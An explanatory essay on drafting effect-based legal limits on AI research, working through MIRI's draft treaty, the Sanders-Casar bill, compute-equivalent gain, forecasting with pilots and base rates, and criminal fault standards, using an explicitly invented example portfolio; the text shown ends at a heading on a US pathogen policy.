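# Making effect-based limits on AI research workable when results cannot be known in advance

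## What an effect-based research rule asks of a researcher

An effect-based rule defines prohibited research by the result it produces, regardless of its subject or method. In AI, the idea appears in proposals to halt or slow the development of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Most of those proposals cap the computing power ("compute") that a developer may use, and some also restrict research into better ways of training models. Such a restriction could prohibit any new method that raises capability by more than a set amount at fixed compute. But nobody knows how much a method raises capability until somebody has tried it, so a researcher may learn from an experiment's result that the experiment was illegal.

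Limits on AI research have some support inside the industry. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Anyone acting on that request would first have to define automated AI research.

### Why restrict research as well as compute

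Compute, algorithms and data together drive AI progress. A cap on compute does not directly stop algorithms from improving, and a better algorithm gets more capability from the same chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, has worked this argument into a draft treaty. The treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller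 runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of the trend. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise holds that a cap on training compute does not pause AI development, even if the cap is below what developers commonly use.

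A treaty could instead lower the cap as methods improve. An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap does this through a conference that reviews the threshold at least once a year. But a cap that falls threefold every year eventually covers home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. This is a large part of why they accept research restrictions they say they dislike.

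The threefold figure may overstate progress under a cap, though, because gains that come from growing compute would stop if compute stopped growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, swapped components of small language models in and out and could account for less than a tenfold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. By their extrapolation, most of the gain they could explain came from two changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates, including three of 2.5 to 3.2 times a year and one of about 9% a year that counts only gains independent of scale.

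That weakens the case for research limits but doesn't remove it. Gundlach and colleagues cite gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer over its predecessor at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is a hundred-thousandth of the proposed cap, so another invention of that kind could produce large gains well below the cap. The historical estimates also come mostly from years when people, rather than AI, did the research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

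Compute rules also have a more practical gap, because the experiments are small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations took less than eight H100 data-centre chips' worth of computing capacity, or about 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities and run anything below 10²² FLOP without approval, so much of the research it aims to stop would fit under both limits.

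### Lists and effects

A list-based rule instead names the prohibited topics, materials or techniques in advance. After the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, for example, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, among other things. A biologist could check a planned experiment against those guidelines before starting it.

Lists also suit inspectors, who can recognise a new algorithm by reading the code but normally need a training run to find out how much it helps. Scher suggests that AI tools could screen all the code at high-risk organisations and flag any novel training algorithm.

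But a list can cover only the techniques its drafter foresees. A list written in 2016 probably wouldn't have included the transformer, which hadn't been published yet. Lists also prohibit a lot of harmless work. A ban on research into learning-rate schedules (plans for how fast a model adjusts during training) would be easy to write and obey, but Gundlach and colleagues found negligible differences between the common schedules. Anyone who wanted to break the rule could also use a well-maintained list to find the most promising forbidden techniques.

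An effect-based rule does better on all of these counts. It covers methods that no drafter imagined, leaves unproductive tinkering alone and tracks what the treaty is supposed to control. A researcher can't escape it by renaming an optimizer. But researchers can't know in advance which work it will restrict. Scher, who leaves open which research a treaty should restrict, calls predicting the downstream effects of research "inherently difficult" and counts this against any scheme that reviews research plans in advance.

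One provision in MIRI's draft requires no forecasting. Inspectors would check that medium-scale training runs use only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist. A newly discovered method would be unapproved by default, and therefore hard to use on monitored chips. The provision does little to prevent the discovery itself, which may happen at 10²¹ FLOP on unmonitored machines.

### How drafters have defined restricted research

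Article VIII of the MIRI treaty combines the two approaches. The broader of its two published wordings covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that "would improve model capabilities" or the efficiency of AI development, deployment or use. It also covers decentralised training, AI paradigms other than machine learning, chip fabrication and chip design, which are subjects a researcher can usually recognise beforehand. The clause on methods is a very wide effect test. It sets no numerical threshold, so on a literal reading a 1% gain is enough. It also has no fault standard, which would state what the researcher must have intended, known or had reason to expect for a breach to count as a violation.

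Scher and colleagues use narrower wording. An improvement has to "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required, and research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis is allowed if it does not advance general capabilities. The article still sets no numerical threshold or fault standard. Their commentary on it uses a looser test, saying the ban needs to cover all research that *might* make AIs more capable or more efficient to train. This matters a great deal because whether research "would" have that effect depends on its result, while whether it "might" depends on what was possible before the run. Almost any experiment on training methods might help, since researchers run such experiments in the hope of finding an improvement.

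Both wordings divide restricted research into two classes. Governments must monitor *controlled* research and open it to an international body, the Research Controls division. They must prevent *banned* research (called "prohibited" in the narrower wording), and nobody may fund, teach or publish it. The division draws the boundary between the classes, moves it when conditions change and answers researchers' questions about it, but it may be no better than the researcher at predicting the result of an experiment. Article VIII doesn't specify which class an experiment belongs to while its result is unknown. The controlled class seems sensible, since monitoring doesn't depend on the outcome.

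The earlier compute-cap draft defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that improves capabilities. This is again an effect test with no minimum size. However, the draft never applies the definition. None of its articles prohibits algorithmic improvement, and it accounts for better methods through regular review of the cap.

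In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its effect test applies to AI systems, whereas MIRI's applies to research. The bill would outlaw any system with a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first characteristic on its list, as quoted by Reason, is the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research. It is unclear how much acceleration counts as "greatly". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would have to submit plans to a new federal department before development, but a plan can't establish what a model will be able to do. Individuals who get this wrong could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill.

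### Compute-equivalent gain and the running rule

A rule that uses words like "significantly" needs a unit of measurement. The usual one is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's result. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) introduced it to measure improvements that developers make after training. Gundlach and colleagues apply it to training methods, where the gain is f if the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f.

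Suppose the old method reaches a certain score with 1.25 × 10²¹ FLOP and the new method reaches the same score with 1.00 × 10²¹. The gain is 1.25 ÷ 1.00 = 1.25. The old method needs 25% more compute than the new one, so the new method needs 20% less than the old.

The same number can cover both halves of the treaty definitions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes algorithmic progress in two ways, as less compute for the same capability or as more capability from the same compute. A researcher can convert a higher score into a gain by estimating how much compute the old method would have needed to reach it. Sometimes no amount would have been enough, in which case the gain is infinite and exceeds any threshold.

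The running example is a rule that prohibits any method with a gain of 1.25 or more. This number is the threshold, and an experiment whose measured gain reaches it is a crossing. No draft contains the number, which is used here to make the arithmetic concrete. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimated gains of about 1.7 for better tokenizers (the software that cuts text into units for a model) and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each input. Both would be crossings. Most of the individual changes they tested themselves gave gains of less than 2, and some had almost no effect.

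A threshold for single methods lets small gains accumulate. Five methods with a 1.24-fold gain each would all be legal, but their gains multiply to 2.9, almost a year of progress at the threefold annual trend. The true total would probably be lower because real gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of only 7.9 from one set of changes that should have multiplied to 21.7. A drafter who worries more about steady progress than about jumps would still want a cumulative limit as well.

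The measured gain also depends on the method the researcher compares with and the scale of the comparison. In the same experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older architecture, the LSTM, was 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. The running rule therefore specifies a reference method and a training scale. It also comes with the generous assumption that once a run is over, anyone can measure its gain reliably and nobody disputes the result. The only uncertainty left is about what the result will be before the run.

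### Decision, measurement, consequence

Suppose a researcher has an idea for a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. She decides in March to try it, expecting a gain of about 1.1. The run finishes in April with a measured gain of 1.3, and in June a regulator opens a case against her.

The rule depends on what the researcher measures in April, but she had to decide in March whether to run the experiment. Until the measurement, nothing distinguished her experiment from a lawful one, and by her own estimate it was lawful. By April the method exists and she knows it works, and a penalty in June cannot erase that knowledge. If the rule is meant to keep such methods from coming into existence, it has to influence her decision in March, when no one yet knows the result.

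Before training starts, a lab can calculate whether a run will stay below a compute cap such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters (the internal numbers in use at each step) times the number of training steps, an approximation that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses, and the lab chooses both in advance. Our researcher has no equivalent calculation for a gain of 1.25.

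Researchers who can't tell where the limit is will tend to stay well short of it. Scher expects that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. For banned research, that drop is the goal. But under an effect-based rule, the same fear also deters experiments that would have ended at 1.05, because in March they may look just like hers. The rule can also discourage measurement, since a researcher who suspects a large gain might not measure it, or might stop at a scale where it is still small.

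The researcher has crossed the limit inadvertently if she neither sought a gain that large nor had good reason to expect one. How often this would happen depends on how well researchers can predict their results. MIRI's draft requires secure arrangements for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries, but it leaves open whether the discoverer has broken the law.

Drafters have several legal responses to choose from, and most of them can be combined:

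- A fault standard makes liability depend on what the researcher intended, knew or had reason to expect before the run.
- Prior notification obliges her to tell an authority about the experiment in advance, with or without waiting for approval.
- Pre-registration obliges her to file a dated prediction, protocol and measurement plan before she starts.
- Staged work with a duty to stop has her begin small, measure as she goes and halt once a stage reaches the threshold.
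- A safe harbour treats her as compliant, even after a crossing, if she met conditions set out beforehand.
- Strict liability penalises every crossing, whatever she intended or expected.
- A hold forbids her to publish, share or use the result, for a fixed time or until someone has reviewed it.

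## Forecasting whether an experiment will cross the threshold

Before a full run, a researcher can look up how often similar experiments have crossed the threshold, run a small pilot, and extrapolate from the pilot to the scale the rule specifies. This gives her a probability, which published evidence suggests will usually be rough.

### Base rates and pilots

The base rate is the share of similar past experiments that reached a gain of 1.25. If a lab has logged 400 optimizer experiments and two reached 1.25, its base rate for optimizers is 0.5%. The base rate depends on which experiments count as similar. A researcher testing a new optimizer could count all changes to the training method, which would give her plenty of cases of doubtful relevance. If she counts only optimizers that work roughly like hers, she may have five cases.

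A lab needs many experiments to show that crossings are rare. If it has run n experiments without a crossing, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. A hundred experiments without a crossing are therefore compatible with a rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the lab would need about 1,500 experiments without a crossing.

A regulator can't estimate the success rate from published papers alone, because they mostly describe ideas that worked and don't show how many were tried. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and warns that the catalogue leaves out unsuccessful experiments. Scher's estimate of small experiments relies on this catalogue. The labs' internal logs would be much more useful.

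Now take the researcher with the new optimizer, and suppose that she runs a small pilot before the full experiment. The pilot suggests a gain of 1.15. She works with the natural logarithm of the gain, because gains multiply and logarithms turn that into addition. From experience, she takes the error in the log gain to be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the true gain has about a two-thirds chance of lying within roughly 10% of her estimate. The chance of a crossing is then

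P(gain ≥ 1.25) = 1 − Φ((ln 1.25 − ln 1.15) / 0.10) = 1 − Φ(0.83) ≈ 0.20

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is 0.83 standard deviations above her estimate, and a normal variable lands at least that far above its mean about 20% of the time. Even a gain of 1.3, the result she went on to measure, had a chance of about 11%.

The estimated chance of a crossing depends heavily on the error she assumes. It is 5% with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 34% with one of 0.20. The normal curve also describes breakthroughs poorly. Here it gives a gain of 2 or more a chance of less than one in ten million, which seems too low for a field that has produced the transformer. A careful forecaster would use a distribution with a fatter upper tail.

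The calculation also ignores how similar ideas have performed. If ideas like hers usually achieve nothing, a good pilot result is partly luck. Suppose that the log gains of past optimizer ideas averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Past experience and the pilot then get equal weight, and her best estimate falls halfway between them, at a gain of about 1.07. The standard deviation of her estimate shrinks to 0.07, and the chance of crossing the threshold falls from 20% to 1.5%.

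Both figures come from the same pilot and differ only in whether past optimizers are treated as a fair guide to this one. A researcher and a regulator could honestly disagree about that. The running example keeps the 20% and assumes the researcher thinks her idea is different enough that the old failures are weak evidence about it.

### Why pilots mislead

A pilot measures the gain at a small scale, while the rule applies at a specified larger one. To estimate the gain at the larger scale, a researcher can train models of several sizes with the old and new methods and fit a curve to each method's results. Gundlach and colleagues did this for several families of models. They took the loss (the model's prediction error), subtracted the part that no amount of training would remove, and fitted a power law to the rest.

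Say the remaining loss is aC^(−α) for the old method at compute C, and bC^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two equal, with the new method using f times less compute, gives a gain of

f = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain measured in the pilot holds at any scale. Otherwise the gain grows or shrinks with compute. Suppose she runs the pilot at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the rule applies at 10²¹, and α is 95% of β. The gain then rises by a factor of 100^0.05, or 1.26, between the two scales. A method that showed no gain in the pilot would cross the threshold in the full run, and a 5% difference in exponents would be easy to miss in a handful of small runs.

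Many changes have about the same effect at small and large scale, so a pilot predicts their effect fairly well. Gundlach and colleagues found almost identical scaling exponents for a modern transformer and for one without several improvements made after 2017. The effect of choosing between two standard optimizers, Adam and SGD, also seemed independent of scale.

The transformer itself was an exception. Its advantage over the LSTM was already growing within the small experiments that Gundlach and colleagues ran, and it reaches a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Another exception is the switch from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling, two recipes for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The two recipes converge in efficiency within the range that the Kaplan team had tested and diverge at larger scales, so a pilot in that range would have given little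 hint of the later difference. Together, the transformer and the switch in scaling account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured in logarithms, and a small pilot would have underestimated both.

Pilots can also overestimate how well an idea will work at scale. According to Scher, industry practitioners find that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. Optimizers are the best-documented case. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and inventors of alternatives have often claimed to train 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer's settings separately. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speed-ups of two of the best, Muon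 and Soap, fell from about 1.3 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times on the largest.

That is enough to determine whether an experiment crosses the threshold of 1.25 and is therefore unlawful. The true gain may be smaller still, because Wen, Hall and colleagues mainly measured how much training text was needed to reach a given loss, and optimizers like Muon can need up to 10% more computation per step.

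Much of the exaggeration came from weak baselines. Several of the earlier claims relied on a training recipe from GPT-3, and adjusting only its learning rate made training a small model up to twice as fast. If a rule used the unadjusted recipe as its reference method, ordinary tuning would count as crossing the threshold. Drafters should therefore specify a well-tuned reference method, and researchers should use the same one in their pilots.

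Stopping a pilot early can also make the worse optimizer look better. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Wen, Hall and colleagues found that two optimizers can swap rank while this happens, sometimes more than once. Even careful teams disagree. Wen, Hall and colleagues found Muon faster than a rival called Mars, but a concurrent re-test by another group ranked Muon lower. The first team attributes most of the discrepancy to batch size, the amount of text processed in each step, which depends partly on how many chips a team has.

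It is also not settled whether these optimizers lose their advantage with scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times over AdamW for Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speed-up depended on a particular rule for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps the model's internal numbers small) as models grow. With a different rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up on the largest model fell below 1.1 times.

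The same optimizer, on a model of the same size, was above or below the threshold depending on how two settings were chosen. In log terms, 1.4 and 1.1 differ by 0.24, so a standard deviation of 0.10 looks optimistic for a new optimizer unless the researcher already knows how to adjust it for scale.

Researchers forecasting the effect of a change to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at least have a good quantity to extrapolate, which is loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it can't help forecast the gain from a better reinforcement-learning method.

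Loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. It would therefore be harder to forecast whether an experiment will cross the threshold if gains are measured on a coding or science benchmark than if they are measured by loss.

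### A pilot can be as large as the discovery

It is difficult to make every pilot small enough to be harmless, because some new methods have taken little compute to develop. Barnett added up all the training runs in the paper that introduced the transformer and got about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. AdamW took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and byte-pair encoding, a widely used method of cutting text into tokens, took 9 × 10¹⁸. The pilot in the example above, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, would use a similar amount of compute to those entire projects. For ideas like these, a pilot meant to forecast whether the experiment will cross the threshold may already produce the new method, so drafters have to decide whether the pilot itself is prohibited.

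These totals cover only the papers that introduced each idea. Barnett notes that checking an innovation at scale often takes much more compute, and that only some of the papers did so. A small amount of compute can therefore be enough to discover a method but not to predict whether its gain will hold at the scale named in the rule. If a regime also caps compute, the cap limits the larger runs that would improve forecasts.

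Excluding experiments that used negligible compute, Barnett found that the compute used in experiments to develop an innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. The trend might not continue under a cap, since researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

Some innovations are much easier to forecast. Nine of the 36 used negligible compute, and various innovations of this sort perform mathematically equivalent operations more efficiently. In those cases the researcher knows before any training that the resulting model will be the same, and a few short tests can measure the speed. If the rule counts arithmetic operations, as the running rule does, a faster way of doing the same arithmetic produces no gain under it.

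### Experts and language models as forecasters

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether experienced researchers can tell which ideas will work. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting past a model's safeguards, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which idea had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. For 45 pairs in natural language processing, they recruited 25 researchers with relevant backgrounds, five for each of five topics. The groups' majority votes were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Using only the best performer on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised this to 60%.

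The experts got 22 of the 45 pairs right, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 63%. They also spent an average of only nine minutes on each answer and were judging other people's ideas, while a researcher planning an experiment may have thought about her own for months. So the test probably understates how well she can forecast the result.

Still, the experts didn't agree with one another much either. Each sided with the group's majority about 75% of the time. If five people guessed by tossing coins, each would side with the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own guess counts towards it. If liability depends on what a competent expert would have predicted, competent experts may well give a court different predictions.

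Language models did better, but only after training for the task. Wen, Si and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Every pair in the full set included at least one idea newer than the model's training data. Models without the fine-tuning were close to chance, even with the same search tool. On 35 unpublished ideas, which other researchers had implemented for an earlier study, the fine-tuned system scored 63.6%. The 63.6% figure is probably the better guide to how the system would perform on a new experiment inside a lab.

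Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result with a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model of 8 billion parameters to predict which idea in each pair scored higher. Its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. However, they selected pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the leaderboard's results, which removed the near-ties. A regulator would most want evidence about near-ties, because an experiment close to the threshold is nearly tied with the legal limit.

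Neither team tested forecasts of how large a gain would be. A model may pick the better of two optimizers quite reliably but be unable to predict whether the winner's gain is 1.05 or 1.5. To support an effect-based rule, somebody would have to collect forecasts such as "a 20% chance of reaching 1.25" and check their calibration, meaning whether about one in five of those experiments reaches 1.25.

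Some newer tests sound relevant but measure other skills. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Because the correct answer in TASTE is an expert's preference, a perfect score would show good judgement of proposals but not an ability to predict the size of gains.

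Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used real experiments in *TasteVal*. They set eight research tasks, such as pretraining or fine-tuning a model, and allowed 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. A person or an AI model proposed one experiment after another, and a second AI wrote the code and reported the results. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempts to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn scored what each participant eventually achieved and did not ask for predictions, so a model could do very well by learning quickly from each result without forecasting any of them.

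Their result matters for base rates. They estimate that the compute advantage of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so the models seem to be improving more at reaching good results quickly than at finding much better ones. But an AI that chooses experiments more efficiently will probably cross the threshold more often in the same number of experiments. If so, a base rate that a lab calculated from its human researchers' 2024 experiments would be too low.

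### Trends also break

A forecast that extends a past trend can greatly underestimate progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old line in February would have predicted a fall of 0.011 over the next six months, but the new line shows a fall of 0.078 over that period.

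The break may partly be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI concedes the held-out dataset is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broader capability indices show no such break. METR tentatively suggests that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens.

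The curve may also have a fairly mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved on to larger runs. gw treats this as the default hypothesis and doesn't claim to know that it is true. If it is right, the curve reflects a backlog of ordinary improvements plus more compute, and a single experiment may be no more likely to cross the threshold than before.

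The curve can't show how often experiments cross the threshold, because it mixes better methods with bigger runs. But it suggests that calculating base rates once and writing them into law would work poorly. A closely watched quantity moved slowly for more than three years and then changed pace within months. A regulator who uses base rates would need to recalculate them often, and would still be late after a change this sudden.

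### The running portfolio

Legal designs are easier to compare when applied to the same experiments. The running portfolio is an invented year of research, with 1,000 experiments in three groups and the threshold set at 1.25. The rates are made up and are not estimates for a real lab. None of the studies above measured such rates.

| Type of experiment | Number a year | Chance that each one crosses | Expected crossings |
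|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 0.2% | 1.8 |
| Promising | 90 | 3% | 2.7 |
| Bold | 10 | 55% | 5.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | 10 |

A routine experiment might tune a setting or remove a component to see whether it had any effect. A promising experiment tests a new idea that might help a little. With the pilot error assumed earlier, a 3% chance of crossing the threshold corresponds to an estimated gain of about 1.04. A bold experiment has an estimated gain of about 1.27, which gives it a slightly better than even chance of crossing. The optimizer with a 20% chance would fall between promising and bold, and real experiments would be spread across the whole range.

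The portfolio also assumes perfect calibration, meaning that in the long run 3% of the experiments with a 3% forecast cross the threshold. Real forecasts would be less well calibrated, and any system that registers predictions in advance would need to check them against results.

Ten crossings is an average. If the experiments are independent, most years would have between 5 and 15. The ten bold experiments produce just over half of the total, and their researchers know that a crossing is likely. The other 4.5, on average, come from the remaining 990 experiments, whose researchers each put the chance at 3% or less. At least one of those 990 would cross in about 99 years out of 100, even though every forecast was correct.

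The routine group is the hardest to check. If its true rate were 0.4% instead of 0.2%, it would produce an average of 3.6 crossings a year instead of 1.8, and chance could easily hide the difference for a year or two.

A prediction tool would help less than its accuracy suggests, because crossings are rare. Suppose a lab had a tool that correctly flagged 77% of crossings and correctly cleared 77% of the other experiments. The 77% is the best accuracy from the tests on pairs of ideas, and using it here is generous because no one has shown that it carries over to thresholds. The tool would flag about 235 of the 1,000 experiments, and about 8 of those would cross. It would wrongly clear about 2 other crossings.

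## Deciding what the researcher must have intended or expected

The researcher with the new optimizer put the chance of a crossing at 20% in March and measured a gain of 1.3 in April. Whether she broke the law depends on the fault standard. American drafters can borrow from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal law. Its four standards, fitted to an effect-based rule, run from the hardest for a prosecutor to prove to the easiest:

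- Purpose: her conscious aim was a gain of 1.25 or more.
- Knowledge: she was aware that a crossing was practically certain.
- Recklessness: she was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a crossing and went ahead anyway.
- Negligence: she should have been aware of such a risk, even if she wasn't. The regulatory phrase "reasonably anticipated" is close to this, because it also depends on what a competent person would have expected.

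A rule can also have no fault standard, and then the April measurement decides the case.

Under any of the four standards, a gain of 1.3 is no longer enough for a conviction, because the prosecutor must also prove something about March. For purpose, the prosecutor must prove what she hoped to achieve, and would rely on her proposal and her messages to colleagues. For knowledge and recklessness, the question is how likely she thought she was to cross the limit, so her pilot results and notes matter most. For negligence, the question is what a competent researcher would have forecast, and the court would have to hear from experts.

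A researcher's purpose is a poor guide to the risk of the research. Nearly everyone who works on training methods would welcome a large gain, and a person can aim for a result that has only one chance in a thousand of happening. Someone else might expect to exceed the limit but care only about making training more stable. A purpose standard does cover a lab that sets out to double its training efficiency in defiance of the rule, and a drafter would want to cover that lab even if its ideas were poor.

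Researchers almost never know the result of an experiment before it is first run. With the pilot error assumed earlier, a standard deviation of 0.10 in the log gain, the researcher would need an estimated gain of about 1.47 to be even 95% sure of reaching 1.25. After April, however, anyone who repeats her experiment knows what will happen. A knowledge standard therefore covers the replication and use of discoveries, but not most of the discoveries themselves.

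A recklessness standard covers more cases, but it gives researchers a reason not to look for risks. A researcher who skips the pilot has no alarming result on file and can truthfully say she was aware of no particular risk. A negligence standard removes that excuse, because a competent researcher would have run the pilot. But the court must then decide what competent researchers would have predicted, and the experienced researchers whom Wen, Si and colleagues tested did no better than chance at picking the winning idea. The court would also already know the result, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

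The word "unjustifiable" is hard to apply in this kind of rule because the gain in capability that the researcher wants is also the harm the rule exists to prevent. A surgeon, by contrast, can justify a dangerous operation by its benefit to the patient. If courts accepted faster training as a justification, they would excuse most researchers who crossed the limit. A drafter should say which benefits count, such as medical uses, or leave justification out of the rule.

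### Cut-offs on the running portfolio

Purpose doesn't correspond to any probability, but a drafter can turn the other standards into cut-offs on the forecast. For the example portfolio of 1,000 experiments a year, these cut-offs work out as follows.

| Cut-off on the forecast | Experiments covered | Expected crossings among them | Expected non-crossings among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
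| More likely than not | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| At least 3% | 100 | 8.2 | 91.8 |
| No cut-off | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

Lowering the cut-off from "more likely than not" to 3% covers another 2.7 crossings and brings in 90 more experiments, about 33 for each crossing. Removing the cut-off covers the last 1.8 crossings but brings in 500 more experiments for each. Those 1.8 come from routine work and are inadvertent under either cut-off. No fault standard that depends on an honest forecast can cover them, because the researchers forecast the risk correctly and were unlucky.

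The higher cut-off is also easier to apply. If errors in the log gain are symmetrical, a crossing is more likely than not exactly when the best estimate is above 1.25, so people don't have to agree on the size of the error. The 3% cut-off depends heavily on that size. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the chance of a crossing reaches 3% at an estimated gain of about 1.14. If it is 0.10, the estimate only has to be 1.04. If it is 0.20, the estimate only has to be 0.86, so the rule would cover an idea that the researcher expects to make training noticeably less efficient. Researchers would have an incentive to overstate their precision, at least for ideas with estimates below 1.25.

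The optimizer example shows the same weakness. The researcher's forecast was 20% when she treated the idea as new and 1.5% when she gave equal weight to the record of past optimizers. Both figures are below one half, so she would not break a "more likely than not" limit whichever is right. Under a 3% cut-off, whether she breaks the limit depends on which past experiments count as similar.

How low the probability cut-off should be depends on how much harm crossing the limit would do. At the threefold annual trend, a single 1.25-fold gain equals about two and a half months of progress. A 3% chance of that seems tolerable, unlike a 3% chance of creating a pandemic virus. A 3% chance of an advance as large as the transformer is more worrying. A drafter could therefore set a lower cut-off for larger gains, but very large gains are the hardest to forecast.

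A drafter must also decide whether to punish researchers for taking a risk, or only for crossing the threshold after taking it. If the law punishes only crossings that the researcher had rated at 3% or more, the portfolio is expected to produce 8.2 violations a year. If it prohibits running any experiment with a risk of 3% or more, all 100 experiments violate it, including the 92 or so that end below the threshold. The second version rightly applies to the decision made in March, and an inspector can enforce it before any crossing occurs, but it also punishes people for experiments that turn out to be harmless.

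### The US pathogen policy of July 2026

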